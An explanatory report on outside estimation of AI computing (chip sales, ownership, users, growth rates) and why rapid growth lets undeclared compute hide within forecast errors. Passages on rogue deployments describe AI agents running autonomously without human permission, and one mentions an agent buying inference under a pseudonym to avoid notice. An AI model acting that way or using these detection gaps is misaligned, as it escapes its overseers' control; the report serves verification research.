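# How fast-growing AI use can hide unexplained computing from outside observers

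## What does it mean to account for AI computing from outside?

Accounting for artificial intelligence (AI) computing from outside means estimating who has and uses AI chips without access to operators' internal records. AI chips are the specialized processors that run AI models, and most of them are in large buildings called data centers. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Data center operators know what chips they have and can find out what the chips are doing. A small field of researchers makes outside estimates from sales figures, company accounts, building permits, satellite images and electricity data. These estimates are interesting mainly because somebody might be using a lot of chips for a purpose they would rather not disclose, and because legitimate use is growing so fast that a large hidden amount could fit within the margin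 of error.

### Chips, and the unit for counting them

AI computing consists of training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. Analysts often measure inference in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Training a leading model uses thousands of chips for months, usually at one site or a few. Inference can require much less hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a personal laptop can run a small model. But a large model needs far more memory than a laptop has, and running many thousands of copies at once requires thousands of AI chips.

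Chips in those numbers leave traces. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI hardware. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and servers, networking and cooling add a good deal more. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts. Such a cluster also needs people to maintain it, since many routine repairs require a technician to unplug something and plug it back in. They cite a training run at Meta in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours.

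In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for counting chips because electricity, though easier to meter, has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that a data center with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and that several such sites could share one training run. AI also accounted for less than a fifth of data-center electricity when they wrote. They would still watch data centers, but they expect chips to be more reliable to track because so few factories can make them.

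Chips differ a lot in speed, so counting them is a poor measure of computing. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because developers now use it widely for inference and, at major companies, for training. Other precisions would usually give similar ratios.

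The unit measures theoretical speed, but useful work also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Estimating the number of chips from the number of tokens, or the reverse, therefore requires knowing which chips are being used.

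### Why anyone would look

Much of the interest in this accounting comes from people who design international agreements on AI, which so far exist only as proposals. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, so someone has to check for large, undeclared uses of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on enforcement, proposes whistleblower programs, sting operations, and interviews with staff ranging from AI researchers to air-conditioning technicians. Teague and colleagues call the undeclared facilities that a state might build "dark compute". They add that governments would want to find these facilities even without a treaty, since deterring a rival's project depends on knowing where its computers are.

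Smuggling is a more immediate reason. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100 chips had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. Investigators here are enforcing an existing law, and the sellers and buyers have ordinary commercial motives.

The unexplained user could also be an AI system. *Progress Report* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company. It also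 expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The finding about hiding applies to companies searching their own systems, with records that outsiders don't have.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reason in *Signals in the Noise* that an AI agent outside human control would need significant computing to run and copy itself, and that more computing would make it more capable. Buying more hardware would therefore make the agent more dangerous but also easier to notice. They add that an agent could avoid acquiring chips by buying inference from commercial providers under a pseudonym.

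The amount of computing that counts as worrying also falls as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. A search fine-grained enough to find a project using 10,000 chips could easily miss one using 1,000.

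### The remainder, and two kinds of anomaly

Outside accountants estimate total computing and subtract the part they can trace to known owners, sites or uses, which leaves a remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, do this with Epoch AI's figures. Of 20.2 million H100e worldwide (they write "chips", but the ownership data are in H100e), 15.7 million trace to a particular company. That leaves 4.5 million, of which about 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.4 million are held by a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research would explain much of this remainder and leave something on the order of a million.

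The size of the remainder depends heavily on how far the computing has to be traced. If naming an owner is enough, the remainder here is 22% of the total. If the computing has to be traced to a building, the remainder is about 85%, because Epoch AI's catalog of data centers, which covers only large facilities, accounted for about 15% of the chips. Naming the user is harder still, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore treats computing used and computing owned as separate quantities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. It lists likely users of the rest, such as smaller developers and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds, but doesn't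 attempt a full breakdown. A large remainder is therefore weak evidence of hidden computing, since it mostly reflects tracing that hasn't been done yet.

Suspicious computing can show up in the figures in two ways. First, chip sales, electricity demand or rental prices may come in higher than expected from the baseline, which is a forecast of how much computing known, legitimate activity will use next year. Testing for this requires a history of the market and a decent model of demand. Second, there may be a gap between sources and uses at a single date, with more chips shipped than anyone can find in use. Testing for this requires separate counts of sources and uses, in the same unit and for the same day.

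Both anomalies occur all the time for ordinary reasons. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributed to rapid buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. A covert buyer of the same size would also have pushed prices up. Sources and uses can fail to match because of the lag between a chip's recorded sale and its first use in a data center. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were operating if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Uncertainty about the lag alone therefore changes the estimate by 4 million H100e, nearly as much as all the computing without a traced owner.

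The two anomalies need not appear together. If a dealer buys 10,000 chips and quietly resells them, sales stay on forecast, and a gap appears only if someone checks whether the chips arrived where they were meant to go. If a company diverts chips it openly owns to a secret project, and would have bought them anyway, there may be no anomaly of either kind.

### Three cases of unexplained computing

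The evidence that could expose unexplained computing depends on where the computing happens. Baker and colleagues separate undeclared work on known clusters from work on hidden clusters. It helps to divide the hidden clusters further by whether outsiders have a correct record of the chips. That gives three cases: chips missing from the records, known chips at an unknown site, and known chips at a known site doing unexplained work.

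The ledger is the outsiders' running record of chips made, sold and owned. Smuggled chips are the standard example of chips missing from it, and they do not always show up in the remainder. They add to the remainder if their trail ends after the sale, but they look fully traced if the ledger still lists them under their first buyer. A chip that nobody counted is also missing from the total, so it adds nothing to the remainder. Uncounted production is probably a minor problem for now. Epoch AI's sales data cover only the five largest designers, but those account for the large majority of AI computing, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert factory could not make frontier AI chips today.

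When known chips are at an unknown site, the ledger lists their correct owner but no address. Most of the world's AI chips are in this position, in most cases probably because nobody has looked for them. But such chips weaken one of Koopmanschap and Barten's inferences, that the million or so chips that might remain without a listed owner are a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound works only if a hidden cluster must consist of chips with no listed owner. A government that told a well-known company to fill an unlisted building would be using some of the 15.7 million chips that the ledger already assigns to an owner.

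In the remaining case, outsiders know the chips, the owner and the building, but are wrong about what the chips are being used for. A company might train a model that it had promised not to train, a cloud customer might lie about its business, or a rogue deployment might run on its own developer's machines. Sales records and satellite images are close to useless here, because nothing about the hardware looks unusual. Bollinger and colleagues note that the most telling signs, such as unusual allocations of computing inside a company, are visible only to people with privileged access. In simulations, the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) can tell hidden training from declared inference, but it requires a power meter on the facility that takes at least two readings a second. Compute accounting is a more thorough remedy, which checks whether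 an operator's declared and verified work uses up the capacity of its chips. Outsiders can use either method only if the operator cooperates and gives them access.

Real schemes could mix the cases. For example, Baker and colleagues mention an undeclared cluster inside a known data center. They also warn that several violations, each too small to notice, might add up to a large one.

### A small invented example

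In a hypothetical country, legitimate users run 100,000 H100e, and outsiders can predict legitimate use to within 5%. Someone then adds a hidden load of 10,000 H100e. If legitimate use stays flat over the next year, outsiders expect a total between 95,000 and 105,000. The actual total is 110,000, which is above that range, so people start asking questions. If legitimate use instead triples to 300,000 and the forecast is just as accurate, outsiders expect between 285,000 and 315,000. The total with the hidden load is 310,000, which is within the range and gives them no reason to investigate.

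Comparing sources with uses does not solve this problem. Suppose tracing normally misses between 2% and 10% of legitimate chips, and misses 6% this year. In the flat market, a normal remainder is 2,000 to 10,000 chips, and the hidden load raises this year's remainder to 16,000, well above that range. In the tripled market, a normal remainder is 6,000 to 30,000, so the 28,000 left over with the same hidden load falls within the normal range.

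The example favors the outsiders by keeping the percentage error fixed, since tripling is harder to forecast than no change. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. If legitimate use had grown 2.7 times instead of three, the forecast would have been wrong by 30,000, three times the hidden load. But a hidden project that tripled along with everyone else would reach 30,000 and push the total to 330,000, making it as conspicuous as it was in the flat market. Growth hides a load that stays the same size or grows more slowly than the forecast errors. How small a load the outsiders can catch also depends on how many misses and false alarms they will accept. A test's detection limit is the smallest hidden load it catches at stated rates of both.

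## How fast is legitimate AI use growing?

The growth rate depends a lot on the unit. Google processed about 330 times as many tokens in May 2026 as in May 2024. The world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents, has followed a trend of about elevenfold growth every two years since 2022. Both figures reflect the same growth in AI, but only the second is much use for estimating how many chips legitimate users should have.

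### Tokens

In his speech *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026), chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, reported that Google's monthly token count was 9.7 trillion in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. The count rose about 49-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. Growth within a year was also uneven. According to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, the count doubled from May to June 2025, reaching 980 trillion, but had risen only another third when Google announced 1.3 quadrillion later that year.

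A narrower count covers the tokens that outside developers buy through Google's API, which lets their software send requests directly to a model. The rate was 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, according to Google (2025). It rose to 10 billion one quarter later (Pichai, *Q4 earnings call*), then to 16 billion (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026), and to about 22 billion by July 2026 (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). The rate tripled in three quarters, equivalent to growing about 4.6-fold a year. The API accounted for only about a quarter of Google's tokens in May 2026. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as the AI summaries in its search engine.

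Token counts grow faster than the number of people using AI. Google's Gemini app went from 400 million monthly users to over 900 million in the year to May 2026, while daily requests rose more than sevenfold. Requests have also become longer. In an analysis cited by The Decoder, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. The Decoder concludes that Google's headline token count is mostly for show, because it reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real usage. Computing effort is what outside observers want to measure, but token counts are hard to convert into it because the effort behind each token keeps falling.

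### OpenAI's power and chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity in electrical power over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those disclosures into H100e. The last column shows the computing divided by the power.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Computing (H100e) | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
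| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | about 500,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | about 640,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | about 920,000 |

Power roughly tripled each year, while computing roughly quadrupled, growing 17-fold in two years. Computing grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt. The ratio for 2023 is imprecise because the 0.2 gigawatts is rounded and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. The computing figures are estimates, with a 90% interval for 2025 of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Epoch AI got a broadly similar result by combining plausible rental prices with press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Neither method includes the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud, which might add around 25%.

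Individual sites show the same difference between computing and power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for the largest data center by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold a year). Somebody who tracks only electricity will therefore underestimate the growth in computing. Better chips also reduce the power that a hidden cluster needs. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would need about 19 megawatts at OpenAI's 2023 ratio of power to computing, and about 11 megawatts at its 2025 ratio.

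Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference, which served around a billion users. In 2024, research and training took the larger share. If those shares also held at the end of each year, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e on inference at the end of 2025, and its inference capacity had grown faster than its total capacity, which increased 4.5-fold. Most of the research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments have no customers and need not lead to a product. An outsider who tried to predict OpenAI's legitimate computing from its users and their tokens would miss about half of it.

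### The world's stock

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of its analysis. Across that interval, the projected number of chips varies widely. Growth of 2.7-fold would take the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 to 54 million in a year, while growth of 4.1-fold would take them to 82 million. The difference of 28 million is larger than the entire starting stock, and it doesn't account for any errors in the chip counts themselves.

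More recent data point to slower growth. In an October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Juniewicz and You found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a rush to buy it. The data hint at a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

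The 3.3-fold rate describes growth in the whole stock, and the 2.5-fold rate describes growth in what buyers add to it each quarter. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches it. Since the stock tripled in 2025, buyers must have added about 13 million H100e that year. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, or 33 million, the stock reaches 53 million, which is 2.7 times the 2025 total. If additions grow at the same rate in 2027, the stock would reach about 137 million, or 2.6 times the 2026 total.

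Spending figures provide a check on the 2.5-fold rate. Capital spending by the largest data-center owners, the "hyperscalers" (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), has been growing by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that chip performance per dollar rose by 45% a year from 2023 to 2025, or 49% after adjusting for inflation. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.45 gives about 2.5. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment, and performance per dollar improves in spurts. But it suggests that the growth in chips has no unexplained component.

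Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read stored data, has grown faster than H100e. Epoch AI finds that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can produce tokens, which may help explain why capacity for agentic inference has grown faster than 8-bit capacity.

### Why tokens outgrow chips

The number of tokens that a company serves in a month is a product of two things:

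tokens = chips × tokens per chip

The growth in chips equals the growth in tokens divided by the growth in tokens per chip. Google doesn't publish its tokens per chip, but Pichai reported that Google cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025, through changes to the models, greater efficiency and better use of its machines. Each dollar therefore served about 4.5 times as much at the end of the year as at the start. If that gain came entirely from more tokens per chip, Google could have served 6.7 times as many tokens with only about 1.5 times as many chips.

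This calculation is rough, partly because the cost figure covers calendar 2025 while the token growth runs from May to May. Part of the saving may also have come from cheaper hardware. If each H100e of computing became cheaper at the 45% rate above, tokens per H100e rose only about 3.1-fold, and Google needed about 2.1 times as much computing. On the other hand, Pichai did not define the "unit". If he meant a request, and requests got longer, the cost per token fell by more than 78% and Google needed fewer extra chips. In all of these cases, Google's serving hardware grew much more slowly than its token count.

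The "chips" in the formula are only the ones serving tokens, which may be a small part of what a company owns. This probably helps explain why Google's tokens grew 330-fold while the world's chips grew elevenfold. Efficiency can account for part of that 30-fold gap, but Google may also have moved chips to language models from other work, such as recommending videos. A company that does this can serve many more tokens while its total stock of chips grows at an ordinary pace.

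An outsider who mistook token growth for chip growth would greatly overestimate how many chips legitimate users need, so a large unexplained surplus would look normal. Efficiency gains have continued in 2026, so last year's tokens per chip is a poor guide to this year's. In July, Pichai said that the cost of a response in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had fallen to its lowest level since launch.

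### Sudden jumps

One company's needs can also change more abruptly than annual growth rates show. Anthropic's annualized revenue (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) was $9 billion at the start of 2026 and $30 billion three months later, according to Epoch AI. It had grown about tenfold during 2025, faster than any company of its size had grown before. A forecast that assumed the same rate would have put it at about $16 billion by the end of March, which is too low by almost half.

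Anthropic's computing grew less abruptly than its revenue, but still very fast. Its spending on computing reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third, and gives annual growth of about fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If these figures are right, Anthropic had most of a year's growth in six months.

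Anthropic got some of its computing from a competitor, xAI, which is Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100 equivalents, which added about a quarter to the 1.19 million that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

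Epoch AI now lists Colossus 1 with SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user. The deal didn't require anyone to make, sell or move a chip, and the world total is the same as before. But until they heard about the deal, any outsider with separate baselines for the two companies would have been wrong about each by 300,000 H100e.

Jumps inside a company can be even harder to see. Pichai said Google's own developers were processing half a trillion tokens a day with AI tools in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day in May, with use doubling every few weeks. Three trillion a day is about 90 trillion a month, nine times what all of Google's products together processed in May 2024. A sixfold rise in two months looks alarming on its own, but it doesn't show in the company's total because developers' use was only about 3% of Google's tokens in May 2026.

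Supply also jumps. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. The increase of a million H100e in one supplier's quarterly shipments is as large as the amount of computing that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained after further tracing of the world's chips.

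### Will the growth continue?

The best reason to expect more growth is that demand for computing still exceeds supply. Pichai said in July that Google was "supply constrained". Alphabet has raised its planned capital spending for 2026 twice, from $175–185 billion early in the year to $180–190 billion in May and then to $195–205 billion in July. Tu (2026), in *Google raises capex outlook as compute demand stays tight, boosting Foxconn*, reports that the company also expects a significant increase in 2027. Google Cloud's backlog of signed business grew from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $514 billion in July. Google Cloud's annual revenue growth rose from 48% in the last quarter of 2025 to 82% in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it was 103%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

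OpenAI's plans imply similar growth. It has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, and has forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than before. Better chips would make its computing capacity grow faster than its power capacity.

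The case for a slowdown is mostly financial. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of the US economy, and takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending exceeded its cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. A company can borrow or use savings to cover the gap, but would find that hard to sustain with 70% growth every year. Alphabet's net income also fell by 24% that quarter, but Xinhua attributes this largely to investment losses, so it is weak evidence about AI. Google Cloud's operating income tripled. Physical supply also limits growth, and EconoTimes reports that Intel could not meet demand because of shortages of packaging, memory and other components.

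Epoch AI gives a separate reason to expect slower growth at the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total, and keeping up a fourfold pace would require capital spending to more than double each year, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. The argument seems right, but the slowdown would be at two companies some years from now, and the world's stock could keep tripling in the meantime.

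For the next year or so, the evidence for continued growth looks stronger, since the shortages are current and most of the financial limits have not yet taken effect. While shortages last, outsiders may do better to forecast chip production than demand for tokens. A slowdown in spending would also take time to show up in the stock. If additions reach 33 million H100e in 2026 and then stop growing, the stock still rises from 53 million to about 87 million in 2027. If additions grow 2.5-fold again, it reaches 137 million. The difference of 50 million H100e is two and a half times all the AI computing sold by the end of 2025.

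## How much of the world's AI hardware can outsiders trace?

Outsiders can trace more than three quarters of the world's AI computing to a named owner, and a little under half to a building. They know much less about who uses it. Most of the public evidence comes from four Epoch AI databases, which cover chips sold, the owners of those chips, the computing available to the largest AI developers, and the data centers where chips run. Epoch AI infers nearly all the figures from financial data, electricity data and photographs, and the resulting errors are often as large as the hidden projects people worry about.

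### Chips sold

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales ledger describes three steps for converting that revenue into chip counts. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's "compute" revenue, which excludes most networking equipment, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's remarks to investors about what is selling. Finally, it divides each model's revenue by an average price estimated from press reports and analysts.

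Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the twelve months to January 2025. If 97% of that came from hardware, hardware sales were about $99 billion. Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100, and the H200 with more memory) made up roughly 80% of those sales, or $79 billion. Epoch AI puts their average price in 2024 between $25,000 and $32,000, with a midpoint of about $28,200. Dividing $79 billion by $28,200 gives 2.8 million chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership ledger, which uses the full model, gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

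Most of the uncertainty is in the price. The two ends of the price range would give 3.2 million and 2.5 million chips. Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, and by one estimate an eight-chip H100 server cost 38% more than its chips. Buyers also get unpublished discounts.

Epoch AI's method varies by chipmaker. For Google's TPUs, it estimates what Google pays Broadcom, then divides that by a price per chip calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips it relies mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed, and for Huawei's on outside analysts. The total by the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, of which Nvidia had sold over 13 million. Epoch AI says most of its 90% intervals for particular chips extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. The total excludes gaming chips and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for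 themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. It includes chips that have worn out, but these are probably a small share because the stock has grown so fast.

### A test against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, through October, not counting China. This gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low.

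That is a good result for a method that starts from revenue and press reports, but the Hopper figure is not an independent test. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales ledger records that in January 2026 the team fixed a bug that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. After the fix, the model gave more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so the team raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to its earlier level.

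The Blackwell figure is more informative. Huang said 6 million, counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip. Rounding can't explain the gap, because 2.5 million chips would have been 5 million by that count. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, set Blackwell prices slightly too high, or underestimated sales of the cheaper versions. The first explanation fits the numbers fairly well. At about $37,000 per Blackwell, moving $17 billion of revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would close the gap and lower the Hopper count to about 3.7 million, which also rounds to 4 million. However, Epoch AI says that Nvidia's remarks about the revenue split were fairly specific.

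The gap looks bigger when measured in H100e. A typical Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the 460,000 missing Blackwells equal nearly 1.2 million H100e, and the 300,000 extra Hoppers offset only a quarter of that. Nvidia had sold these chips openly, and Epoch AI has more confidence in its Nvidia estimates than in any others.

Later corrections have been about as large. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing by 36%, mainly because it decided that Google had moved to newer models sooner than it had assumed. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%. For the roughly 3.7 million H100e of TPUs that Google owned at the end of 2025, a revision of that size amounts to about a million H100e. In March Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure, which removed about 0.7 million H100e.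 In April it found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" owners. The error had inflated both "other" and the world total by about a million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership ledger. Epoch AI made all three corrections in under three months, and none of them involved concealment.

### Sold but not yet running

Some of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not running yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers for someone else. The servers then have to reach a data center, and technicians have to install them. Epoch AI has little direct evidence on how long this takes. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, disclosed in 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and later that year that it had cut this to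 weeks. Epoch AI assumes a deployment lag of 1.5 to 6 months.

Epoch AI estimates how much AI hardware was running from how much chipmakers had sold by an earlier date. A one-quarter lag gives 16 million H100e, the amount sold by the end of September 2025, and a two-quarter lag gives 12 million, the amount sold by the end of June. The 4 million difference is roughly what chipmakers sold in a quarter.

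The possible error grows as chip sales grow. If quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold in a year, as the recent trend suggests, chipmakers will sell about 10 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026. Misjudging the lag by one quarter would then put the estimate of running chips off by about 10 million H100e.

A single average lag can also mislead. In early 2025 many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 systems had to wait months because the racks overheated, so an unusually low share of the chips sold was running, and an average lag would overstate the number in use. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of the opposite error, in which two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go into service at once. If sales are growing fast, applying a one-year lag to every chip would give too low a figure, because the chips installed at once are a large part of what is running.

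Long delays across the whole industry would probably show up eventually, since customers have little reason to keep buying chips they can't install. Delays to particular shipments are harder to notice, because a chip in a warehouse looks the same in sales data as one running in an unlisted building.

### Owners, and what "other" means

Some chips are easy to assign to owners. Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to a single category for Chinese companies. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and seldom says how much each one buys. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI uses outside estimates to divide that half among them. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, and the research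 firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hoppers in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta.

Epoch AI then checked these shares against capital spending. In the analysts' figures, Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, which seems unlikely given Meta's heavy spending on AI that year. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. The adjustment is reasonable but still a judgment, and each percentage point of Nvidia's cumulative sales equals about 130,000 H100e.

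Hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google has about 25%, and Chinese companies together have just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. In the version of these data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, computing equivalent to 4.5 million H100 chips had no named company, and 3.36 million of that was listed under "other".

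These figures are in H100e, so they don't show the number of physical chips. Epoch AI's sales model includes 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which total 6.8 million chips but about 10.7 million H100e. The 3.36 million H100e under "other" could in principle be as few as 1.3 million Blackwells, or far more than 3 million older chips.

The "Other" category consists mostly of owners that Epoch AI does not list separately. Epoch AI's *FAQ* names several kinds. The most important are probably the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that focus on AI. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data centers. At OpenAI's ratio of computing to power at the end of 2025, that would be about 780,000 H100e, or nearly a quarter of the category. There are dozens of smaller neoclouds. The category also includes businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories, and projects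 supported by governments outside the United States. Those government-supported projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI puts some owners it can estimate confidently, such as Tesla, in the category too, to keep its charts simple.

Epoch AI calculates "other" by subtraction, so it includes errors made elsewhere. If Epoch AI underestimates Microsoft's purchases, "other" grows. If it overestimates Nvidia's total sales, its figures for "other" and most of the named owners grow in proportion. A covert buyer using an obscure company would also be in this category, but the April correction alone equaled almost a third of it.

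### Users

Knowing who owns a chip often doesn't reveal who uses it. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft rents some of the computing it gets from neoclouds to its own customers. Someone running a model on a CoreWeave chip may therefore be renting it from Microsoft, which rents it from CoreWeave. Even Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, has signed a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026.

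The third ledger, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), so far covers only the five American developers with the most computing. Epoch AI models each developer separately. It draws every uncertain input at random many times, then reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results. The estimates for the end of 2025 follow.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
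|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about two sites |

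SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because its parent company has described the hardware at its two main sites in some detail. The estimate was slightly lower, at 615,000 H100e, when Epoch AI launched the ledger in September. OpenAI's estimate also has a fairly solid basis, and a second method, based on cloud spending, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million for the end of 2025. But the two methods gave about 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024, so their close agreement in 2025 may be partly luck.

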